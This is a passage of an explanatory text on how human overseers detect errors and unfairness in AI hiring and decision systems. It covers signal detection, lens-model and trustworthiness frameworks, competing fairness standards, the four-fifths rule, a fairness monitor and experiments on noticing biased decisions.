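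Each cue therefore has an *ecological validity*, which is how closely it correlates with the truth, and a *utilization*, which is how much it influences the judgment. People judge well when they rely most on the cues with the highest validity. The manager at first overlooked the poor sound, which is a good cue that Tomasz's score is wrong. A smart-looking screen may also reassure her, even though it has nothing to do with whether the score is right.

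An overseer can detect many errors using a single valid cue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 interview scores are wrong, 100 recordings have poor sound, and 30 of the wrong scores come from those 100 recordings. An overseer who flags only the scores from poor recordings catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 70 of the 950 correct scores, about 7%. By the usual formula, her d′ is about 1.7, even if she reads none of the transcripts. But she misses the 20 errors that have other causes.

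The company would need to know these figures before relying on the cue. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) treats ecological validity as a cue's relevance and assumes that only external knowledge can establish it. For interview scores, somebody therefore has to listen to a sample of good and bad recordings and check how often the scores are wrong.

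Later psychologists turned the lens into an equation. Imagine that the manager rates how wrong each of several hundred scores looks, and an expert works out how wrong each one really is. In its simple form, the equation is:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here r is the correlation between her ratings and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the available cues predicts the truth. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her ratings, which shows how consistently she uses them. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is high when she gives the cues the right relative weights.

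If Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.9 and G is 0.5, the correlation between her ratings and the truth is only 0.36. Teaching her the right weights would raise G to 1 and the correlation to 0.72. But if the cues on her screen are so poor that Rₑ is 0.3, the same teaching could raise the correlation to no more than 0.27, and the company should improve the cues first.

The full equation has a second term, which covers valid judgment that a weighted sum can't capture. Tomasz needs this kind of judgment because a garbled sentence in a noisy recording suggests a faulty transcript, while the same sentence in a clear recording suggests a confusing answer. If he gave garbled sentences one fixed weight, he would get one of these cases wrong.

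### Judging the system as well as the score

The manager's general opinion of the AI system also affects how she reads each case. In their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, Schlicker and colleagues explain how people form such opinions. It combines the lens model with David Funder's 1995 account of how people judge personality. They distinguish a system's *actual trustworthiness*, which nobody can observe directly, from its *perceived trustworthiness*. The two match when relevant cues exist and are available, and the person detects them and uses them correctly.

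Three of these conditions are almost the same as the monitoring preconditions of Gaube and colleagues. The relevance condition is useful because people can notice and confidently use a meaningless cue. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human-like features, which tend to increase people's trust in a system even though a developer can add them to any system, however bad. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, makes a similar point about interface design. It also proposes applying the model to how users perceive a chatbot's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), which would bring the model closer to error detection.

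In this model, actual trustworthiness depends on both the system and what the person wants from it. A novice who would do worse alone may reasonably find 85% accuracy good enough, while an expert may require 95%. A system can also perform differently for two people who have the same standard. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two patients who both want software to classify skin cancer with 90% accuracy. If it is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, it meets that standard only for the patient with light skin. The interview software could likewise be good enough for native speakers but not for Tomasz.

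Standards also influence which cues people look for, so an overseer with only a vague idea of fairness may not know what would count as evidence of an unfair output. She may also not notice that she and her colleagues disagree about what fairness means. Schlicker and colleagues describe Alice, who thinks a fair system treats everyone equally, and Bob, who thinks it gives more to those who contribute more. Both want the system to be fair, so they assume they agree.

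The model's second level concerns how opinions of a system spread. Much of what the manager knows about the software comes from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call such information *secondary cues*. Suppose the developer tests the software on clear recordings and reports 95% accuracy. A certification body awards it a label, the head of personnel praises it at a staff meeting, and the manager opens Tomasz's transcript believing that the software is excellent. She never learned that the test recordings were clear, though nobody lied to her. Secondary cues save time, since she could never test the software herself, but they also reflect the standards of whoever passed them on, which she may not know.

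An overseer can use all her evidence well and still be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues call an assessment *accurate* if it matches the truth and *justified* if it makes appropriate use of the cues the person had. When the manager saw only the number 54, her assessment that it was acceptable was justified but inaccurate. Like the operator with the four unreliable gauges, she needed better information.

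The model has one limitation for anyone who wants to catch errors. A manager who knows that a system is right 95% of the time knows how common errors are, but not whether Tomasz's score is one of them. In signal detection terms, this knowledge should affect her threshold but not her d′. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that users face both questions, how often the system is wrong and whether a particular output is wrong. An opinion of the system helps with single cases only if it is specific enough. It would have helped Tomasz if the manager had thought the system was unreliable on noisy recordings, rather than just quite reliable overall.

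### What an overseer needs besides evidence

Suppose the manager plays the recording and realizes that Tomasz is well qualified. That alone does not guarantee him an interview. Most of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight matter both before and after she spots the error.

| Condition | Definition | Role in detecting the error | Role in acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
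| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation she has to decide in | Knowing that the score is probably wrong | Knowing that a new recording would help |
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Little | Being able to change the score or invite him anyway |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and follow it through | Staying attentive until applicant 83 | Carrying out what she has decided |
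| Fitting intentions | She wants what her role requires | Making the effort to look | Being willing to object |

Epistemic access by itself doesn't explain how an overseer comes to know anything. The three monitoring preconditions, which all fall under it, help explain this, but not why someone with a good screen and good training stops looking. Sterz and colleagues argue that self-control often has to come before epistemic access, since a manager whose mind has wandered doesn't take in the evidence.

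They also expect 14 of their 16 influences on oversight, including training, exhaustion and time pressure, to affect epistemic access, but only 5 to affect causal power, which suggests that much of oversight depends on knowledge. These are judgments about what usually matters rather than measurements, and the number of influences doesn't prove that each is strong.

A conflict between two roles can keep an overseer from correcting an error she has recognized. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, the same person has to prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite more people who look less suitable on paper, these duties conflict, and she may knowingly leave the problem alone.

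Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight requires these three and the right intentions. So the manager who saw only the 54 was not responsible for the miss, because she lacked epistemic access. If she had heard the recording and could have invited Tomasz but chose not to bother, she would have been responsible, but her oversight would still have been ineffective because she lacked the right intentions.

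In their definitions, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since a factory robot and a university admissions system call for different kinds of control. So an auditor can't use the conditions alone to decide whether a particular manager knows enough. The boundaries between the conditions are not completely fixed either. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list all four conditions in the summary, but the abstract of one talk lists three, with "control and power" combined.

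### Understanding what went wrong

Research on people and machines dealt with much of this before the current interest in AI. At the same seminar, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many supposedly new problems of AI oversight are not new. In an important earlier systematic review, *Understanding human management of automation errors* (2014), McBride, Rogers and Fisk divide error management into detecting an error, understanding it and correcting it.

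The understanding step is easy to overlook. A manager who only feels that the 54 is too low might run the same recording through the software again and get the same result. Or she might raise the score to 70, which gets Tomasz an interview but leaves other noisy recordings unchecked. If she understands that the noisy audio lowered the score, she can ask him for a new recording and look for other applicants with the same problem.

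McBride and colleagues sort the influences on error management into automation, person and task variables, which resemble the system, person and task factors of the signal detection account. They add a fourth group, *emergent* variables. Workload would be a natural example because it can depend on a combination of factors. A hundred transcripts may be light work for an experienced manager with a good search tool but too much for a beginner without one. If so, a company can't judge the workload by examining the software or the manager alone.

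### What each framework predicts

According to all these accounts, an overseer needs good information and has to use it well. But the accounts differ on which further mistakes a company should expect.

| Framework | A prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Signal detection model | Changing the rewards for flagging moves hits and false alarms in the same direction and leaves d′ alone |
| Monitoring preconditions (Gaube and colleagues) | Improving one step achieves little while another step blocks the evidence |
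| Lens model | Two overseers with the same cues differ in accuracy because they weight them differently, and the cues limit both |
| Trustworthiness Assessment Model (Schlicker and colleagues) | A label or a colleague's praise changes how someone assesses a system that has not changed |
| Four conditions (Sterz and colleagues) | An overseer who has correctly identified an error still fails if she lacks the power, self-control or will to act |
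| Error management (McBride and colleagues) | An overseer who detects an error without understanding it may correct it badly or miss related ones |

Markus Langer and Kevin Baum both co-wrote the signal detection account, the monitoring preconditions, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model and the four conditions, so these recent frameworks are not independent and the overlap between them is weaker support than it looks. The account by McBride and colleagues came a decade earlier from a different group, so its agreement with them about detection and correction is stronger support.

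Researchers have tested some parts of this account much more than others. The signal detection model has the most direct evidence, including the word-puzzle experiment on AI advice. On the use of cues, Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which lay people gave more weight to a few of their own experiences than to large-scale test results, and in which early errors affected people's opinions of a system more than later ones. These findings support the idea that people weight cues badly, but they concern opinions of a system, and someone who misjudges a system overall might still recognize a garbled transcript.

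The Trustworthiness Assessment Model as a whole has less evidence behind it, and Schlicker and colleagues write that each of its concepts still needs empirical evaluation. In a follow-up, *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues held 51 interviews with 65 people about a virtual doctor based on a language model. Some participants trusted it completely, some not at all, and many only under certain conditions. They differed in their standards and in how they found and used cues, and they cared whether third parties were involved in developing and testing the system. These findings fit the model well, but interviews about trust can't show which way of using cues would catch the most errors.

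The four conditions rest mainly on a philosophical argument about what "effective" means, so the influences that Sterz and colleagues list are easier to test in experiments than the definition itself. Gaube and colleagues have applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics by filling in a documentation template for each. This usefully revealed unclear responsibilities in the hiring case, but they didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

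The order of the monitoring steps would be fairly easy to test. A company could give one group of managers the unmissable warning, another the training, a third both, and a fourth neither. In the example with 40 wrong scores, the group with both should interpret 24 correctly if the two effects add up, and closer to 32 if the evidence has to pass through one step to reach the next.

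## What counts as an unfair output

Anyone who plays the recording can confirm that Tomasz's 54 is wrong. Unfairness is harder to confirm, because two people can agree on every fact about an applicant and still disagree about whether her score was fair. So counting an overseer's hits and misses requires first choosing a *fairness standard*, the rule for deciding whether an output or a set of outputs is fair. The choice matters because the same outputs can be fair under one standard and unfair under another.

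### One set of invitations, several verdicts

*Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar outputs. The applicant who lost nine points over parental leave could complain under this standard. *Group fairness* compares whole groups, such as women and men. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, describe it as the requirement that groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. There are several ways to make that precise:

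- *Equal selection rates*: the same share of each group gets an invitation.
- *Equal error rates*: a qualified applicant has the same chance of an invitation in every group, and so does an unqualified one.
- *Equal precision*: the same share of each group's invitations goes to qualified people.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the delivery company, and 20 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified.

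| | Women | Men | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations per 100 applicants | 24 | 45 | Unfair by equal selection rates |
| Qualified applicants who get one | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | Fair by equal error rates |
| Unqualified applicants who get one | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | Fair by equal error rates |
| Invitations that go to qualified people | 16 of 24 (67%) | 40 of 45 (89%) | Unfair by equal precision |

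If the manager flags these invitations as unfair to women, her flag counts as a hit if fairness means equal selection rates, but as a false alarm if it means equal error rates. By the standard of equal precision, the system seems too lenient toward women, because a third of the women it invited are unqualified, compared with a ninth of the men.

Adjusting the system would not satisfy all three standards. In a group where a share b of the applicants is qualified, let t be the chance that a qualified applicant gets an invitation and u the chance for an unqualified one. Then:

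selection rate = bt + (1 − b)u = u + b(t − u)

Equal error rates mean that t and u are the same for women and men. If b differs between the groups, their selection rates must differ too, unless t equals u, in which case the system can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. The odds that an invitation goes to a qualified person, bt / ((1 − b)u), also differ between the groups unless u is 0, which means the system never invites an unqualified applicant. So the conflict arises for any system that is useful but imperfect.

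One could dispute b itself. If the company calls people "qualified" when they resemble people past managers rated highly, and those managers underrated women, the figure of 20 women is too low and equal error rates will preserve the old bias. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) adopt a distinction from legal scholarship between *bias-preserving* and *bias-transforming* standards. Bias-preserving standards, such as equal error rates, take past outcomes as their benchmark. Under bias-transforming standards, somebody has to decide instead which differences between people the system may reflect.

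The figures in the table don't show whether the system treated similar people alike. The four qualified women who weren't invited may have had less experience than the 16 who were, or just as much. A system could also choose 35 men by comparing them carefully and 35 women by lottery. The selection rates would be equal, but a well-qualified woman who lost the lottery would have good reason to complain.

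### Three women of ten and four men of ten

The hiring example from Langer and colleagues, in which a system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, relies on the *four-fifths rule*, a popular version of equal selection rates. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, sets out the rule in its hiring guidelines. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In the example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.

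This is very weak evidence that the system is biased. Suppose it treats everyone alike and each of the 20 applicants independently has a 35% chance of an invitation. The women's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the men's about 36% of the time. Since the rule applies to men too, a fair system would fail the test about 72% of the time.

If the number of invitations is fixed at seven and they are handed out at random among ten women and ten men, the women get three or fewer exactly half the time, because seven can't be split evenly and each group is equally likely to get more. Fisher's exact test, a standard check of whether a difference could be due to chance, uses this kind of calculation.

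In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim point out that changing one decision can reverse the result in groups of ten. If the system had invited four women and three men, the same rule would have shown adverse impact against men. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* reports simulations in which the rule often showed adverse impact when the groups did not differ. Adding a test of statistical significance removed many of these false positives. The EEOC guidelines also make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and aren't statistically significant.

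How much the weakness matters depends on what the company uses the ratio for. If its written standard is that no group's selection rate may fall below four-fifths of another's, the set with three women is unfair by definition, even if the gap arose by chance. If the standard is instead that the system must not put women at a disadvantage, a low ratio is only a cue that it may have done so.

US courts have treated the ratio as a cue in cases of *disparate impact*, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. As Raghavan and Kim explain, judges can find disparate impact even when the ratio is above the limit, and can reject the claim when it is below. After applicants show a statistical disparity, the employer can respond by showing that the practice is related to the job, and the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory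 alternative. Developers are therefore mistaken to treat the ratio as proof of legal compliance.

The commission also voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection standards that contain the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers remain liable for disparate impact, so they still need a way to detect it.

### Unfairness that shows only over many cases

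The same ratio is much more informative in a larger set. Suppose the overseer flags any set of invitations in which the women's selection rate is below four-fifths of the men's. The table compares a system that gives everyone a 35% chance with one that gives women 30% and men 40%.

| Applicants in the set | False alarm rate (equal chances) | Hit rate (women's chances are lower) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
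| 10 women, 10 men | 36% | 54% | 0.5 |
| 100 women, 100 men | 12% | 62% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 women, 1,000 men | below 0.1% | 85% | 4.7 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of cases the overseer looks at roughly triples d′, by the same square-root rule that applied to the four gauges. This happens even though she is no more skilled or attentive than before.

If ten women and ten men apply each month, a manager who checks a fair system every month will on average flag it about four times a year for disadvantaging women. Waiting ten months to judge all 200 applicants together would give her better evidence. But if the system is biased, about ten fewer women than men will have had interviews by then.

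An overseer who sees one application at a time can't see selection rates, but she may get a faint signal by comparing each score with the one she expected. Suppose the manager estimates every score from the résumé, and her estimates differ from a fair system's scores with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the system takes six points off every woman's score, her d′ for a single score is 6/12, or 0.5. If she flagged every score more than three points below her estimate, she would catch 60% of the lowered scores and wrongly flag 40% of the unaltered ones. An analyst who compared the average discrepancy for 50 women with that for 50 men would have a d′ of 2.5. Using the same three-point threshold for the difference between the averages, the analyst would detect the bias 89% of the time and wrongly report bias 11% of the time when there was none.

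This works only if the manager's estimates are free of the same bias. If she also expects six points too little from women, the discrepancy disappears, and the analyst who relies on her estimates won't find it either. Something like this may happen in practice. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a workshop held that year in which participants studied two decision-support systems, one from healthcare and one from welfare. They concluded that developers had built both systems on the biased intuitions of the people who were later meant to check them, which made it hard for those people to recognize unfairness. These were participants' impressions of two cases, so they show that the problem is possible, but not that it is common.

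More data doesn't help if the groups of applicants stop being comparable. Suppose the system invites 80 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men. The company then advertises to women who have never worked as dispatchers, 200 more women apply, and the system invites 40 of them. More women than before get interviews, but their selection rate falls to 120 of 400, or 30%, while the men's stays at 40%. The ratio is 0.75 again, this time because the company recruited more women. Under the EEOC guidelines, a large difference may not count when special recruiting has made the pool atypical. The guidelines also cover the opposite problem, in which a small difference hides a larger one because the employer discouraged women from applying.

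### A monitor for individual fairness

Biewer and colleagues designed a tool for overseers who judge one person at a time. It looks for violations of individual fairness by comparing each real applicant with invented ones. For a given pair, the condition is:

difference between their scores ≤ f(difference between the applicants)

The function f sets the largest acceptable gap in scores for two people who differ by a given amount. In an older definition by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, this limit is the difference between the people multiplied by a constant. Biewer and colleagues allow any function, so a company can tolerate small jumps in the score without tolerating equally steep rises over a larger range. Someone also has to decide how to measure differences between applicants and between scores. Biewer and colleagues call f and these two measures together a *fairness contract*.

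When an applicant's data come in, the monitor invents a similar applicant, runs the invented data through the AI system and compares the two scores. It repeats this with other invented applicants, searching for the one that breaks the limit by the most or comes closest to breaking it. *Taming the AI Monster*, a shorter account of the same tool by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, explains that real applicants are not enough because an overseer can't count on someone else having applied with exactly the characteristics that would expose the unfair treatment.

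When the time for the search runs out, the monitor reports the worst case it found:

fairness score = (allowed gap − actual gap) / allowed gap

A fairness score of 1 means the two applicants got the same score, and 0 means the gap between their scores is exactly at the limit. A negative fairness score alerts the overseer, who then also sees the invented applicant and that applicant's score.

Suppose the delivery company's contract treats parental leave as irrelevant and allows a gap of 3 points between otherwise identical applicants. The monitor copies the applicant who scored 66, removes the leave, and gets a score of 75 for the copy. The fairness score is (3 − 9) / 3 = −2, so the gap is three times the limit. Now suppose the contract instead counts eight months of leave as eight months less experience and allows a 10-point gap for that. The applicant has still lost nine points, but the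 fairness score is now (10 − 9) / 10 = 0.1, and the manager gets no alert. The monitor can apply a contract to thousands of applicants, but somebody has to choose the contract first, and Biewer and colleagues say there is no default.

The monitor also leaves the interpretation to the overseer. In their fictional example, a university employee called Unica oversees the scores of 4,096 PhD applicants, and three of them get a negative fairness score:

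- Alexa has a low score. Her invented counterpart scores much higher, although the only difference is that his university is one place *below* hers in the official ranking. Unica discovers that most students at Alexa's university are people of color, while this is not true of the other university, so she suspects racial discrimination.
- John has an average score, and his counterpart scores much lower. Unica looks at his grades and his test result of 13%, decides that his score is too high, and rejects him.
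- Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart has an average one. Unica thinks his score is too high as well, but he would have gone through to the next round anyway, so she changes nothing.

Unica learns from the alert only that two scores are inconsistent under the contract. She has to work out which is wrong, whether the invented applicant could plausibly exist, and whether there is a good reason for the difference. Biewer and colleagues let the monitor consider implausible counterparts because they would rather send Unica some false alarms than miss unfair treatment. This is sensible if she has time to examine each alert, but otherwise she may start to ignore them.

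A negative fairness score proves that the system has broken the contract, but a positive score doesn't prove compliance, because the search may have ended before finding the worst counterpart. Biewer and colleagues warn that an interface must not suggest otherwise. The monitor also covers only unfairness that arises inside the AI system, so it would probably not help Tomasz. The system receives the garbled transcript and may score all similarly garbled transcripts alike, even though an applicant with a better microphone would not have had a garbled transcript.

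Group unfairness is also outside its scope, although Biewer and colleagues suggest that an analyst could search the monitor's logs for groups that often get negative scores. Unica would not need to know who belongs to which group. But they demonstrated the monitor only on a toy example and had not yet tested it with people. The paper clearly describes what an overseer would need to detect one kind of unfairness, but there is no evidence yet that overseers who have the monitor catch more unfair outputs.

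### Who sets the standard

EU law does not settle which standard applies. Corrêa and colleagues found five mentions of fairness in the 144 pages of the AI Act and no definition in its binding articles. A recital in the preamble links fairness to equal access, gender equality and the absence of discriminatory impacts, but it sets no threshold for how large a difference is too large. The provider, the deployer (here the delivery company), the courts and the overseer each have some claim to decide.

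The provider knows the system best and can test it on far more people than any one customer can. It might, for instance, promise that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. But it doesn't know who applies to the delivery company or why. The deployer knows this but has an interest in calling an inconvenient result fair. Corrêa and colleagues criticize the Act for leaving most decisions about oversight measures to providers, who lack this knowledge, without requiring them to cooperate with deployers. They want providers and deployers to talk before anyone uses the system.

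Courts have the final say, but they usually get involved after the harm, and they don't set a numerical threshold for unfairness. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, EU judges have relied less on statistics than on context and intuition when deciding whether a group suffered discrimination.

The overseer sees the individual case and may know something that no general standard anticipated. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of an employee who misses deadlines after a personal loss. A system with rigid metrics would mark the employee as underperforming, while a manager with some empathy could allow for the loss. But two managers may allow for different things and so treat similar applicants differently, which would itself violate individual fairness.

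Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law and is not bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness. That seems legally right, since a company can't reduce applicants' rights through a technical manual. But a hiring manager with a hundred scores to review in one afternoon would have to make the kind of judgment that judges make over months, with lawyers arguing both sides. It would be more reasonable for her employer to turn the law into a written standard before she starts, using legal advice and the provider's test results, and to let her depart from it if she gives reasons.

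### Proving that the machine had too much influence

The disagreement over standards also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for automation bias. Suppose the manager approves the invitations for three women and four men, and a rejected applicant claims that the manager just deferred to the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that calling the manager's decision biased presupposes an unbiased, true outcome to compare it with. Such an outcome exists for a misread résumé, but not for the invitations as long as the provider, the company and the courts apply different standards. The manager can say that she considered the matter and found nothing wrong. Bias is even harder to establish in legal proceedings, because the only way to check whether a judgment was correct is to hold another legal procedure.

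Even with an agreed standard, bias could be hard to prove. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and a lawsuit may concern only one. Re-creating the manager's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine how the oversight worked, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. If the manager approved a hundred scores in forty seconds, she can't have applied any fairness standard, so nobody needs to decide which standard was correct.

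Their argument is strongest for a single past decision. With many decisions, a company can show that the system influenced people even without knowing which decisions were right. It can give two groups of managers the same applications and reverse the system's recommendations for one group. If that group's choices reverse too, the recommendations caused the change. Wilson and colleagues used similar logic when they varied the recommendations for candidates of matched quality. Calling the influence *undue* still requires a standard, but sometimes a very modest one is enough. If managers choose between equally good candidates only because of an arbitrary recommendation, the choice is unfair under almost any version of individual fairness.

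### Does a standard only rename the disagreement?

A skeptic could object that all this gives a moral disagreement a technical name. The company picks equal error rates as its standard of fairness, counts the manager's hits and misses, and reports a d′. If a woman objects that the company should interview as many women as men, the company counts her complaint as a "false alarm" without answering it, as though she had made a factual mistake.

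The objection is right that a hit rate for unfairness is never a purely factual finding. "She catches 80% of unfair outputs" means that she catches 80% of the outputs that violate a particular standard, and a company that leaves out the standard is misleading people. But refusing to choose a standard doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the manager reviews 40 weekly sets of invitations and flags 12. Under equal selection rates, 10 of the sets are unfair, and she has flagged 8 of those and 4 of the 30 fair ones, so her d′ is about 2. Under equal error rates, a different 10 sets are unfair, and she has flagged 3 of those and 9 of the 30 fair ones. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate are then both 30%, so her d′ is 0. She detects unfairness well by the first standard and no better than chance by the second, so nobody can say how good she is without naming a standard.

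Naming the standard also makes it easier to challenge. If the company writes down that parental leave must not count against anyone, applicants, unions and regulators can object to the rule or ask for a stricter one. If each manager follows her own sense of fairness, they can object only to individual decisions, most of which they never see. The standards also agree on some cases. A company can score the same flags under two or three of them and check whether its conclusion about the manager depends on the choice.

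None of this shows that a particular standard is just. If the standard is unjust, an overseer who catches every violation of it makes the process more consistent but no fairer. The company should therefore let her note, separately from her flags, when a score meets the standard but still seems unfair to her. If many of these notes concern the same kind of applicant, the standard may need correcting.

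## Whether people notice unfair decisions: the experiments

A company with a written fairness standard can count how many violations its overseers catch, but experiments have rarely done the equivalent. Most studies of how people recognize discrimination show each participant only a few scenarios, often just one, and seldom include fair ones. Without fair scenarios, a study can't measure false alarms, so a participant who sees discrimination everywhere scores as well as one who judges accurately. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) designed a task that avoids this problem in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*. To their knowledge, nobody had previously measured both people's sensitivity to discrimination and their threshold for reporting it.

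### Reviewing 256 pay decisions

In the Bias Detection Task, participants review pay-raise decisions at a large company. Each employee has three performance scores, and a panel of supervisors has granted or denied the raise. Participants first learn what a correct decision looks like by predicting the panel's decisions from anonymous employees' scores and finding out whether they were right. Nobody tells them the rule, which is that employees deserve a raise if their three scores average more than 3.5. They can move on once they have predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly.

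Participants then hear that people have complained about biased decisions and that the company wants an independent review. They review 256 cases, each now with a name and a portrait, and flag any decision that might be biased and needs a closer look. All the cases are close calls, with averages near 3.5. A flag counts as a hit if the decision breaks the rule and as a false alarm if it follows the rule.

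Study 1 had 247 participants. The panel wrongly denied raises to 32 women, half of those who deserved one, and wrongly granted raises to 32 men, half of those who didn't. It decided the other 192 cases correctly. Participants had a d′ of 1.66 and a c of 0.15, which corresponds to catching about 75% of the unjust decisions and wrongly flagging about 16% of the just ones. They were about as sensitive as Ines, the overseer with a d′ of 1.68, and slightly more reluctant to object.

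Their threshold depended heavily on what the panel had decided. It was 0.52 lower when the panel had denied a raise than when it had granted one, while sensitivity hardly differed. Applied to the average participant, these figures give roughly the following rates:

| | Panel denied the raise | Panel granted the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust decisions flagged | 83% | 66% |
| Just decisions flagged | 24% | 11% |

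So participants missed about a third of the undeserved raises but only about a sixth of the undeserved denials. (The larger Study 3 did find a higher d′ for denials, but only by 0.07.) If hiring managers behave the same way, they will question a low score more often than an undeserved high one. That matters when interviews are limited, because an undeserved invitation takes a place from someone else.

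### Seeing the bias one expects

Participants in Study 1 were also slightly more willing to flag decisions that fit the stereotype of pay discrimination, in which women miss out and men benefit. The shift was about 0.10, enough to change the flagging rates by a few percentage points. Participants may have held this stereotype before the task, or they may have noticed during it that this panel disadvantaged women.

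To find out, Jakob and colleagues showed one group in Study 2 (487 participants) the same pattern as before and another group its mirror image, in which the panel wrongly denied raises to men and granted them to women. In Study 3, with another 487 participants, the panel made as many unjust decisions about women as about men. Afterwards, participants rated the panel's gender bias from 0 (against men) to 4 (against women), with 2 meaning no bias.

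| Panel's actual bias | Extra readiness to flag stereotypical cases | Average rating of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Against women (Study 2) | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| None (Study 3) | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| Against men (Study 2) | About 0 | 1.6 |

Both explanations were partly right. The shift differed across the three rows, so participants did not rely only on the stereotype, but it did not reverse in the last row, as it would have if they had relied only on what they saw. The ratings follow a similar pattern. Participants could tell which gender the panel favored, but they rated a bias against women as further from neutral than an equally large bias against men, and they saw a slight bias against women where there was none.

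This is fairly encouraging, because after 256 cases people had some idea of the overall pattern of group unfairness without any statistics. But they may have needed to know what to look for. In Study 4, 240 people reviewed a panel that assigned trainees to one of two departments according to their aptitude. Both departments had the same pay and reputation, so neither assignment was worse. The errors had the same structure as in Study 1. The panel wrongly sent some women to the second department and some men to the first, but never made the opposite errors.

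In the placement task, the extra readiness to flag denials disappeared, as expected when neither decision does more harm. Participants also barely noticed the pattern of errors. They rated the kinds of error that occurred as only 0.16 standard deviations more frequent than the kinds that never did, compared with 1.2 in the pay task. Jakob and colleagues suggest that stereotypes direct people's attention to the patterns worth checking. Another possible reason is that the placement errors did less harm, so people had less reason to track whom they affected.

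Either way, an AI system can have biases that match no familiar stereotype. The delivery company's software might mark down everyone whose résumé uses a certain layout, one that a local training center for refugees recommends. A manager who is alert to sexism and racism could review hundreds of these scores and never think to compare layouts.

### Two stages of judging a decision unfair

To conclude that a decision was discriminatory, an observer has to make two judgments. She first uses a merit standard to work out what the right decision would have been. If the actual decision was different, she then judges whether the person's group membership explains the difference. For the applicant who took parental leave and scored 66, the manager first has to realize that the woman deserved about 75, and then that she lost the nine points because of the leave.

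Study 5 isolated the first stage by having 243 people decide for themselves who should get a raise, using the rule they had learned, instead of reviewing a panel. They tended to grant raises when in doubt, and this tendency was about as large as the extra readiness to flag denials in Study 2 (0.29, against 0.24). But they didn't significantly favor either women or men. Jakob and colleagues infer that the two threshold effects have different causes: people flag more denials because they apply the merit rule generously, so more denials look wrong to them, and they flag more stereotypical cases because of how they explain a decision that already looks wrong.

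This inference assumes that people apply the rule the same way when making their own decisions as when reviewing someone else's, so Jakob and colleagues present it cautiously. If the inference is right, a clearer cut-off for what counts as deserving should reduce the first effect, and accurate information about where discrimination occurs should reduce the second.

The comparison also helps explain why participants missed a quarter of the unjust decisions. People who only had to apply the rule had a d′ of 1.89, not much higher than the 1.78 of people who reviewed the panel in Study 2, so most of the difficulty seems to have been judging whether three scores averaged more or less than 3.5. If the screen had shown the average and the cut-off, participants would probably have caught nearly every unjust decision, even if they were no better at thinking about discrimination.

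### From a human panel to an AI system

All the decisions in these studies supposedly came from a human panel, and no participant checked the output of an AI system, so applying the results to AI is an inference. That inference seems safer for sensitivity than for the threshold. Comparing three scores with a decision is the same task whether supervisors or software made the decision. But people's readiness to suspect bias depends partly on who they think discriminates, and they may expect software to be either more neutral or less neutral than a panel of supervisors.

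Even for human decisions, the results may not carry over to everyday oversight. Participants had just practiced a simple rule that settled every case, whereas a hiring manager seldom has such a rule. Participants also knew about the complaints, and between 25% and 38% of the decisions were unjust. If unfair outputs are much rarer than that, an overseer will probably need more evidence before she objects.

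The d′ values also measure something narrower than how well people detect discrimination. In Study 3, the unjust decisions had nothing to do with gender, but flagging one still counted as a hit. A participant could have done very well by ignoring the portraits and checking only the scores. The measure suits an employer whose fairness standard is that everyone who meets the merit rule gets a raise, but it would be less useful to one who wants to know whether overseers can tell a sexist decision from a careless one.

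The participants were White native English speakers under 50 from an online panel, and all the portraits showed White people, so the studies didn't measure how well people detect racial discrimination. Men had a slightly higher d′ than women in all five studies (by 0.22 in Study 1), but this isn't a good reason to prefer male overseers. Jakob and colleagues think the difference may come from who chose to take part and who stayed. In Study 1, about 40% of the women but only 24% of the men dropped out.

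### Following a biased recommendation

In most of the experiments with real or simulated AI systems, people make a decision after seeing a recommendation. In a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, how much people followed a biased system depended on how strong the bias was.

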